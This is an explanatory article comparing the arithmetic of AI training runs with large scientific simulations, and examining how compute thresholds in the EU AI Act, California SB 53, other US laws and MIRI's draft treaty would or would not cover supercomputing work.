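# Distinguishing AI training from scientific supercomputing under compute caps

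## Compute caps, simulations and training runs

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A reporting threshold is also set as a number of operations, but a developer whose training run passes it may continue training and must notify an authority, publish a safety plan or meet some other duty. The European Union and California both have reporting thresholds in force. Caps have so far only been proposed, for example in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people.

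Climate scientists, astrophysicists and nuclear weapons laboratories also do arithmetic on this scale when they run simulations, which step known physical equations forward in time or solve them directly. Many of the supercomputers they use contain graphics processors, the same general type of chip on which AI companies train their models. A cap stated only as a number of operations does not specify which operations count. It also needs a definition of training and a way to tell whether a given job fits that definition.

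*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what regulators could ask of companies that rent out computing power, distinguishes a workload's magnitude (how much computing it uses) from its class (what kind of work it is). A provider can estimate magnitude from a customer's usage records without knowing what the customer ran. For most customers that is enough, because no single job can use more computing than all of the customer's jobs combined, so if the total is below the threshold, every job is too. Class matters only for the few customers whose total exceeds the threshold, probably including large scientific computing centres.

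Even within AI, measuring training compute requires deciding which operations to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends leaving out experimental runs that a developer discards. It would count the games that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program for the board game Go, played against itself to produce its training examples. The search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that thresholds are practical only with clear accounting standards on such questions.

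### Operations, speed and number formats

Computers store most scientific numbers in floating-point form, as digits and an exponent, like 3.14 × 10⁻⁴. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP also stands for the plural, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP used ten million billion billion operations.

FLOP counts total operations, while FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second. They differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, although writers often use "FLOPs" for both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI treaties, notes that an agreement can set its limit in either measure.

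The total number of operations a computer performs is its speed multiplied by its running time. A machine that does 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) performs 10²² in under three hours, 10²⁴ in about twelve days and 10²⁶ in a little over three years. Two American supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, have peak speeds above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, though real programs usually run well below the peak.

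A computing speed must also be stated with its number format. Double precision (FP64) uses 64 bits per number and keeps about sixteen decimal digits. FP32 keeps about seven, FP16 about three, and the 8-bit formats roughly one. Physics has needed many digits because rounding errors can build up over many steps and spoil the answer. AI training can use less precise arithmetic because it consists of small, noisy corrections.

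Each halving of the bits per number typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware, according to Erben and colleagues, and a model trained in FP32 does only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. Developers therefore have good reason to use short formats. In a plain FLOP count, one 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as one 64-bit multiplication, though it carries far fewer digits.

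### One step of a simulation

Heat spreading through a block of metal makes a simple example. The programmer divides the block into a three-dimensional grid of small cells and stores one temperature, T, for each cell. Physics supplies the update rule. Over a short interval, each cell's temperature moves towards the average of its six neighbours:

new T = T + r × (sum of the six neighbouring temperatures − 6 × T)

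Here r is a fixed number that depends on the metal, the width of the cells and the length of the interval. The rule takes nine operations per cell: five additions for the sum, two multiplications, one subtraction and a final addition.

A large grid does not fit on one computer. A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, and each node holds one block of the grid. The cells on the surface of a block have neighbours on other nodes, so before each update every node exchanges its outermost layer of temperatures with the nodes that hold adjacent blocks. Then all the nodes apply the rule, the simulated clock moves forward by one interval, and the cycle repeats.

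The total is operations per cell × cells × steps. A grid with 10,000 cells on each side has 10¹² cells, and a million steps on it would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a thousandth of the lowest threshold in the draft treaty. Production codes need far more operations per cell, because they track velocities, pressures or chemical species as well as temperature. Halving the width of the cells in the heat example multiplies the total by 32, because there are eight times as many cells and the time step must shrink to a quarter of its length to keep the calculation stable.

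### One step of training

A language model's computation is largely multiplication by stored numbers called parameters. The model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters until those probabilities fit real text well.

Each step begins with a batch of text. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next; the size of the error is the loss. In the backward pass, they work back from the loss through the same chain of multiplications and compute, for every parameter, how a small change in it would alter the loss. That set of numbers is the gradient. In its simplest form, the parameter update is then:

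new parameter = old parameter − (small step size × its gradient)

The simplest way to split the work among many chips is to give each one a different part of the batch. The chips must average their gradients before the update, so information has to travel among all of them, whereas in the heat simulation only neighbouring blocks had to exchange data.

The cost follows from the structure. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4. The update itself hardly matters, because it happens once per batch and a batch can hold millions of tokens. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

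training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7 per cent more. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

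A second way to estimate the figure is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed achieved. Language model training usually achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of peak. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16. At 40 per cent of peak, they would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the two to four months that large runs usually take.

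Neither method can distinguish AI training from scientific computing. The rule of six requires a count of training tokens, which a hurricane simulation doesn't have, so it applies only to jobs already known to be training runs. The hardware method works for any job, so its result doesn't indicate what the job was. Erben and colleagues run into the same limit within AI, where a hardware total doesn't show how many operations went to each technique.

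The simulation and the training run do similar arithmetic. Both store many numbers, update them by a rule, exchange data between chips and repeat. In the simulation, the numbers are temperatures that describe a piece of metal at one instant, and an equation known beforehand fixes how they change. In the training run, the numbers are a model's parameters, which change in whatever direction improves a score, and the finished set is a tool that people can apply to new inputs. Some scientific calculations also adjust numbers to improve a score, however, so a definition of training based on that feature alone would include them.

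### Why some people want caps and others doubt them

Supporters of a cap argue that a developer can work out the number of operations before training begins, but finds out what a model can do only afterwards, when it may be too late to contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and sets its limit low for that reason. Doubters reply that operations are a poor measure of danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that does more computation each time it answers a question. Anthropic has since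 provided evidence for this view. It trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Others object to the burden. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a 10²⁵ cutoff could favour rich laboratories over small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

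The objection about capability is strong against any threshold that stays fixed for years. It is weaker against counting operations at all, since a regulator can revise the threshold, but the revisions may well bring it closer to the amount of compute that ordinary science uses. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a regulator who wanted to keep catching it would have to lower the threshold to match.

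Recommendations conflict on whether thresholds should rise or fall. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ so that officials could focus on the ten to twenty most advanced models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

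MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that thresholds should not be so low that they interfere with computing outside AI, and that 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists and ordinary users would never cross it by accident. The second claim is probably right, since sixteen H100 chips would need about a week of continuous work to get there. But a national laboratory's machine could do as many operations in an afternoon, so the laboratory's protection has to come from how the draft treaty defines training.

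### The thresholds

Of the rules below, only the draft treaty would forbid anything based on an operation count. The EU's lower figure, 10²³ operations, is only indicative. The European Commission chose it as typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset (about 17 trillion tokens by the rule of six), and its guidelines allow for exceptions above and below it. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole European market, but the developer may argue otherwise.

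| Operations (FLOP) | Rule | What follows above the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft treaty | Training needs advance approval and monitoring | Proposed |
| 10²³ | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban on further training of an existing model beyond this amount | Proposed |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines on the AI Act | Model probably counts as general-purpose, if it generates language, or images or video from text | In force, but not legally binding |
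| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban on training | Proposed |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and report incidents | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Duties on developers, including published safety frameworks and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

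## How many operations large simulations use

Large simulations exceed the lowest of these thresholds but fall well short of the highest. A cosmology simulation that occupied most of Frontier for eight days used about 3 × 10²³ operations. That is thirty times the threshold above which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for training, and about a third of the threshold above which it would ban training. It is less than a hundredth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. None of the thresholds would have applied to the simulation, because they cover only training.

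### Machine speeds

The TOP500 project ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test program that solves a very large set of linear equations in double precision. Only five machines exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on it. The speeds below are from the June list (TOP500, 2026). The top ten kept the same order in the November list, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). The fastest is LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, that contains no graphics processors.

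Dividing a threshold by a machine's speed gives the time the machine needs to reach it. At 1.353 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, Frontier would need about 739,000 seconds, or eight and a half days, to reach 10²⁴ operations.

| Machine | Linpack speed (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 1.3 hours | 5.3 days | 53 days | 1.4 years | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
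| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 1.5 hours | 6.4 days | 64 days | 1.8 years | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 2.1 hours | 8.6 days | 86 days | 2.3 years | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 2.7 hours | 11.4 days | 114 days | 3.1 years | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 1.000 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 116 days | 3.2 years | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

The yearly totals assume that every chip runs all year, which doesn't happen in practice. Even on that assumption, none of the five machines would reach 10²⁶ operations in a year of 64-bit work. El Capitan would fall short even at its theoretical peak of 2.82 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. All five would pass 10²⁵ operations within four months.

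Smaller machines can pass the lower thresholds too. The twelfth on the November list, a new system at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, has a Linpack speed of 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and would perform just over 10²⁵ operations in a year. The five-hundredth would pass 10²² in about six weeks.

### What programs achieve in practice

Linpack speeds overstate what most simulations achieve. Linpack mainly multiplies dense blocks of numbers, so a chip can reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory. In the heat simulation described earlier, the chip does only nine operations per cell before it must fetch the next one, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. TOP500 also publishes results for a test called HPCG, which resembles such simulations because each unknown in its equations depends on only a few neighbours. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), Frontier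 reached 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on this test, about 1 per cent of its Linpack speed. El Capitan also reached about 1 per cent, and Aurora about half of 1 per cent.

A third test, HPL-MxP, does most of its arithmetic in short number formats and then refines the answer. DataCentreNews UK reports that Frontier scored 11.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on this test, more than eight times its 64-bit speed. The table compares what Frontier could do at each of these speeds and at the speed of the cosmology simulation.

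| Speed assumed for Frontier | FLOP/s | Time to 10²⁴ | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG (64-bit, limited by memory) | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| Cosmology simulation (mostly 32-bit) | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 28 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Linpack (64-bit) | 1.35 × 10¹⁸ | 8.6 days | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Theoretical peak (64-bit) | 2.06 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 days | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| HPL-MxP (mixed precision) | 1.14 × 10¹⁹ | 24 hours | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |

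The highest yearly total is about 800 times the lowest. Running HPCG-like work on all of Frontier for a year would take fewer than 10²⁴ operations. Frontier can exceed that number in a day of mixed-precision work.

The shortcut in *Governing Through the Cloud* clears any customer whose total computing is below the threshold. At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it would clear a year of 64-bit work on any of the five machines, but not a year of mixed-precision work on Frontier. At 10²⁵, it would not clear a year of most kinds of work on Frontier.

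### A simulation with a published speed and duration

The cosmology simulation, Frontier-E, is a good test case because its developers published both its speed and its duration. Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale*, describe how they followed four trillion particles of gas and dark matter through the history of the universe, in a cube 15.3 billion light-years on a side. The run took 196 hours on 9,000 of Frontier's 9,408 nodes. They measured a sustained speed of 420.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Multiplying the two gives:

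(4.205 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s) × 705,600 seconds ≈ 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP

This is probably a little high, because the measured speed applies only to the part of the program that solves the physics. That part took about 83 per cent of the time, and analysis, data storage and other tasks took the rest. Counting only the solver's time gives about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The team measured the speed early in the simulated history, when matter was still evenly spread. Later, as galaxies formed, the chips ran at 28 per cent of their peak, up from 26.5 per cent, so the early figure seems a fair basis for the whole run.

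Even this careful measurement involved choices. The team read the chips' performance counters for one process on each node, multiplied by the eight processes per node and added up the nodes. They counted a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two operations and a function such as an exponential as one, although a chip does more work to evaluate the function. They counted only 32-bit operations, leaving out the 64-bit arithmetic in the long-range part of the gravity calculation, which took 1.7 per cent of the run.

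An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the running time would overestimate the number of operations. The 9,000 nodes have a theoretical peak of 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. At that speed the run would come to 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the level of the draft treaty's ban, although the measured total is well below it. If the inspector assumed 40 per cent of peak, a reasonable figure for language model training, the estimate would be about 4.9 × 10²³. That is still too high, because Frontier-E ran at about 24 per cent of the machine's peak.

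Computing centres usually grant time in node-hours (one node for one hour). Frontier-E used about 1.76 million node-hours and averaged 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in each. At the same efficiency, a project granted a million node-hours a year would do 1.7 × 10²³ operations. It would need about 6 million node-hours to pass 10²⁴ operations and 59 million to pass 10²⁵. Only about 82 million node-hours are available on Frontier each year, so a single project is unlikely to pass 10²⁵ there.

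### Runs without a published total

Few large simulations come with the figures needed for this calculation. The winner of the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award, has a published speed but no published duration, so nobody outside the team can tell which thresholds it passed. The Chinese team calculated the electronic structure of FeMoco, the cluster of atoms where a bacterial enzyme turns nitrogen into ammonia. Their program sustained 1.456 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in double precision and 5.626 × 10¹⁸ in mixed precision on 20,480 of LineShine's nodes, as 赵 reports in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (2026). At the double-precision speed, it would pass 10²² operations in under two hours and 10²⁴ in eight days, or in about two days at the mixed-precision speed.

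Other teams report no operation rate. A finalist for the climate prize the same year simulated the world's weather at a resolution of 1.5 kilometres on 24,576 accelerator chips. Its developers reported a speed of 205.7 simulated days per day, according to 赵 in *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (2026). That figure is useful to forecasters, but converting it to FLOP requires knowing how much arithmetic each simulated day takes.

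*Exascale-ready HemeLB for large-eddy simulation of full-human arterial blood flow* (2026) has a similar gap. Its program divides the arteries into a lattice of points and updates about 6 trillion points a second on 8,192 of Frontier's nodes. If each update takes 250 operations, a plausible figure for this method, the program runs at only 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and would need about eleven weeks on most of the machine to pass 10²² operations. The total also depends on the spacing of the points. The researchers compare a 20-micrometre spacing with a 100-micrometre spacing that approximates the smallest eddies. The wider spacing needs 125 times fewer points and a fifth of the time steps, so it cuts the number of updates per heartbeat by a factor of about 625.

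These examples suggest that a simulation can fill an exascale machine for weeks without coming near the higher thresholds. Simulations limited by memory speed may not reach even 10²³ operations. Programs such as Frontier-E and the FeMoco calculation are the most likely to come close to the higher thresholds, because they do a great deal of arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory.

### What counts as one run

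Machines as large as Frontier are interrupted every few hours on average. Frontier-E's program therefore saved the position and state of every particle after each of its 625 steps, so the team could restart it from the last saved step. If a regulator counted each restart as a new run, any stretch shorter than about 6.6 hours would stay below 10²² operations. AI developers also save and resume their training runs, so they could easily evade a limit on each separate job. A workable count has to add together all the jobs that continue the same run from its saved states.

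It is less clear whether to count related simulations. *OpenCosmo* (2026), which describes a public portal for the results, treats Frontier-E as a pair made up of the full simulation and a matching one with gravity but no gas physics. A gravity-only run of the same size took just under 12 hours, so at the same speed it would have used about 1.8 × 10²² operations, which hardly changes the total. The team had also run a set of medium-sized simulations on another supercomputer, Perlmutter, to calibrate their models of stars and black holes. Counting several full-sized runs would raise the total a great deal, since four simulations like Frontier-E come to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

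Scientists often run many versions of one simulation, called an ensemble, to see how much the results vary. Frontiere and colleagues expect faster machines to make larger ensembles possible, including some that supply data for machine learning. Whether the operations used in those simulations should count toward the trained model's total is a separate question.

For an AI model, the natural total covers every job that updates the same parameters. The nearest equivalent for a simulation is every job that continues from the same saved state. Frontier-E's restarts would then count together, while the members of an ensemble would count separately because they pass no data to one another. This seems the fairer comparison, and it keeps Frontier-E below 10²⁴ operations. A regulator who added up a whole research project, or everything a machine ran in a year, would find totals above 10²⁴ far more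 often, but would be comparing many simulations with one training run.

### Converting 64-bit operations

The draft treaty counts either the total operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit (FP16) operations, whichever is higher. It gives no conversion factor, but its measure of chip capacity multiplies operations by the number of bits. Under the same convention, one 64-bit operation equals four 16-bit operations, and one 32-bit operation equals two. An 8-bit operation would equal half a 16-bit operation, but it counts as one because the treaty uses the higher total.

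Under this rule, Frontier-E's total doubles to about 6 × 10²³ because its solver mostly used 32-bit numbers, but it would still be below the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. The same number of operations in 64-bit arithmetic would count as about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold. At Linpack speed, Frontier would pass 10²⁴ in 2.1 days instead of 8.6, and El Capitan in 1.6 days instead of 6.4.

A simulation's total would depend on the machine if "equivalent" instead meant the number of 16-bit operations that the same chips could have done in the same time. LineShine's mixed-precision score is 3.6 times its 64-bit speed, and Frontier's is 8.4 times. Aurora's is 11.5 times, as *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026) reports 1.012 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 11.64 × 10¹⁸ in mixed precision. Counting bits avoids this problem, although chips that emulate double precision by combining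 several shorter operations would need their own rule.

The treaty's rule multiplies the count for 64-bit work by four but makes little difference to companies that train in 16 or 8 bits. It does not apply to ordinary simulations, because they are not training. It matters for scientific calculations that might count as training, possibly including the FeMoco project, which represents the state of the electrons with a neural network, according to 第一财经's *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破* (2026). At the team's published speed, such a calculation in double precision would reach the treaty's ban after two days, compared with eight days without the multiplier.

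One advantage of the rule is that it can leave a team with little to gain from changing number format, as the same project illustrates. Multiplying the project's double-precision speed by four gives 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, close to the 5.6 × 10¹⁸ it achieved in mixed precision. If most of the mixed-precision operations used 16 bits or fewer, an hour on LineShine would count for nearly the same amount in either version.

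### What happens if thresholds fall

Scientific computing is easiest to separate from AI at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because the fastest machine cannot do that many 64-bit operations in a year. At least twelve machines could pass 10²⁵ in a year, but a run as efficient as Frontier-E would take about nine months on Frontier to get there. Such a run would reach 10²⁴ in four weeks, and Frontier-E itself exceeded 10²³.

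Better training methods create pressure to move down this scale. Anthropic used such methods to train Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many of them used considerably fewer, as Kaplan reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, notes that Anthropic's claim covers only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argues, as IT之家 reports, that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ alone left the 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish expects the lower threshold that Anthropic favours to cover more of its own models.

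If a threshold fell threefold each year, matching the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, it would reach Frontier-E's total in a little over three years from a start of 10²⁵ operations, or in about one year from 10²⁴. Both could happen sooner, since MIRI says that more recent data show a much faster trend.

Growth in scientific computing would add to the overlap, but much more slowly. The combined Linpack speed of the 500 listed machines rose by only 4.4 per cent in the six months to November 2026. The list had 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But scientists can use far more operations on existing machines by adding more physical detail. Frontier-E needed about 16 times as much computation with gas included as the gravity-only version did.

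Another option is a limit based on pretraining loss, the error a language model makes in predicting text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. A hurricane simulation has no such loss, so this kind of limit could be tightened indefinitely without restricting it. Kaplan supports developing shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, and notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A regulator would also need to know which jobs were training language models before asking for their loss.

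## Laws that attach the threshold to a trained model

The thresholds in force in California and the European Union apply to AI models, and the operation count is only part of how these laws identify a regulated model. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same structure. A scientific simulation does not produce a model. Frontier-E produced a record of where four trillion particles went, and the heat calculation produces a grid of temperatures. If these laws reach only models, a simulation could use far more than 10²⁶ operations without triggering them, and legislators would not need to write an exclusion for it.

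Whether that is right depends on how each law defines a model and what counts as training one, but none of the laws defines "training".

### The American definitions

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, builds its definition in layers:

- An artificial intelligence model is a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that affect physical or virtual surroundings.
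- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations".

The definition of an AI model would not reliably exclude simulations. A weather program computes a forecast from temperature and pressure readings, which a lawyer could describe as inferring outputs from inputs. The definition of a foundation model excludes simulations much more reliably. For example, a program that simulates heat flow is not trained on a data set, because a programmer writes its update rule from a known equation, and it can compute only heat flow.

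Legislators seem to have treated the operation count as less basic than the test of generality. They had already defined a class of models by its generality. Before passing the bill, they narrowed it by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

SB 53 comes closest to explaining training when it defines a model weight, its term for a parameter, as a number that is "adjusted through training". The compute that a developer must add up under the law is all used to make or change a model: the original training run, later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning and other material changes.

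The law also applies before a model is finished, to a developer who has started training and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. It still does not cover simulations, because a physicist who starts one does not plan to produce a foundation model.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. New York's legislature had first approved a test that combined 10²⁶ operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

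New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models", and Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's researchers shared computing power. An astrophysicist who runs a simulation could not rely on this exemption, because the work is not research regarding AI models, but would not need it.

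The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions of foundation and frontier models. In both Illinois and New York, "person" covers only individuals and nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency cannot be a frontier developer. This exclusion may not cover the largest scientific centres, because private contractors run Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore for the US Department of Energy, and a court might well treat a contractor as nongovernmental. The definition of a model is a more reliable basis for exempting their simulations.

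Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models developers had to report, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and a separate reporting rule for computing clusters. The biological threshold deliberately covered some scientific models, but it would not have covered a simulation of a protein folding, however large, because such a simulation does not train a model.

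A later executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gave no operation count. It left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(63) defines as models that display "significant generality" and are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct ...". The definition lists training on large amounts of data as a typical feature but contains no operation count.

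Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A model that is not general-purpose can exceed that threshold without triggering the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose, so neither provision covers a simulation.

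The Act does not define training either, though its definition of "training data" refers to fitting a system's learnable parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two more specific ways to count training compute. To check whether a model is general-purpose, a developer counts the compute that contributes directly to "parameter updates in the model". For the higher threshold, the developer must count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, which can include some of the computation that produced its training data. Both counts include only computation that contributed to a particular model, so neither applies where no model results.

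The guidelines treat operations in every number format equally, unlike the draft treaty, which would give extra weight to 64-bit arithmetic. They let developers use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent.

Two further provisions protect scientists who do train models. The obligations apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, so they usually do not cover a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it for its own experiments. But the European Commission also counts internal use as placing on the market when it is essential to a product or service for others, which could apply to a weather service that issues forecasts from its own model. Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts AI models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development, but the Act has no clause for simulations.

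| Rule | What the number attaches to | Operations | Defines "training"? | Wording on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Foundation model | 10²⁶ | No | None in its definitions |
| New York RAISE Act | Foundation model | 10²⁶ | No | Exempts academic research on AI models at the state's universities |
| Illinois SB 315 | Foundation model | 10²⁶ | No | Giving others a model mainly so that they can research it does not count as deploying it |
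| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | AI model | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological sequence models | No | Lower threshold for one kind of scientific model |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | 10²⁵ | No | Exempts models built and used solely for scientific research |

### Models with the same count and different treatment

In the Commission's guidelines, the criterion for a general-purpose model combines 10²³ operations with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, so the operation count alone is not enough. The Commission singles out language because, it says, a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output brings.

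To choose the figure of 10²³, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models, with estimates ranging from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. An earlier draft had proposed a different figure and included several examples below 10²³. The Commission dropped those examples because academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained the models purely for research, and it did not think they were typical of the models the Act should cover.

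The guidelines then work through examples, most of which involve exactly 10²⁴ operations:

| Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Model of general text from the internet and other sources | Yes | Probably |
| Speech transcription | Yes, because it produces text | No, if it does only this |
| Raising the resolution of images | Yes, because it produces images | No, if it does only this |
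| Chess or video games | No | No, if it does only this |
| Weather patterns or physical systems | No | No, if it does only this |

All five models used the same number of operations. The Commission treats them differently because they differ in the kind of output they produce and the range of tasks they can do.

The weather model is out of scope for two reasons. It does not meet the criterion, because it does not generate language, or images or video from text. It can also do only a narrow set of tasks, which the guidelines treat as confirmation. If a developer added a chat feature so that farmers could ask about tomorrow's rain, the model would generate text and the first reason might no longer apply. The developer would then have to rely on the model's narrowness, as the developer of a transcription model already does.

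The Commission's example allows a lot of compute for science. It would leave a model trained with 10²⁴ operations outside the rules, even though the developer trained it in the ordinary sense of the word. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training at that amount, which is more than three times what Frontier-E used.

### Does the definition exclude every simulation?

None of these laws would cover an ordinary simulation. A version of the Frontier-E cosmology simulation with 300 times as many particles might use about 10²⁶ operations, but its output would still be a catalogue of gas and galaxies. That catalogue would have no trained parameters, and nobody could adapt it to write code or translate a letter.

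Some scientific calculations need the generality test as well. Frontier-E's developers calibrated their models of stars and black holes by adjusting numbers until the results matched observations, which a broad reading of "training" might include. The FeMoco project is closer to AI training because it produces a trained neural network, but that network describes only one chemical system, so it lacks the breadth that California and the EU require.

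A language model can meet the generality test even if its purpose is scientific. If a physics institute used 10²⁴ operations to train a model on textbooks and papers, and the model could write, program and answer questions on many subjects, it would probably count as general-purpose in the EU. The institute could claim the research exemption only while it used the model solely for research.

The table compares three ways to write a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It assumes that each calculation exceeds the threshold.

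| Calculation | Threshold on any computation | Threshold on training any model | Threshold on training a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmology simulation | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| Weather-forecasting model | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| General language model | Covered | Covered | Covered |

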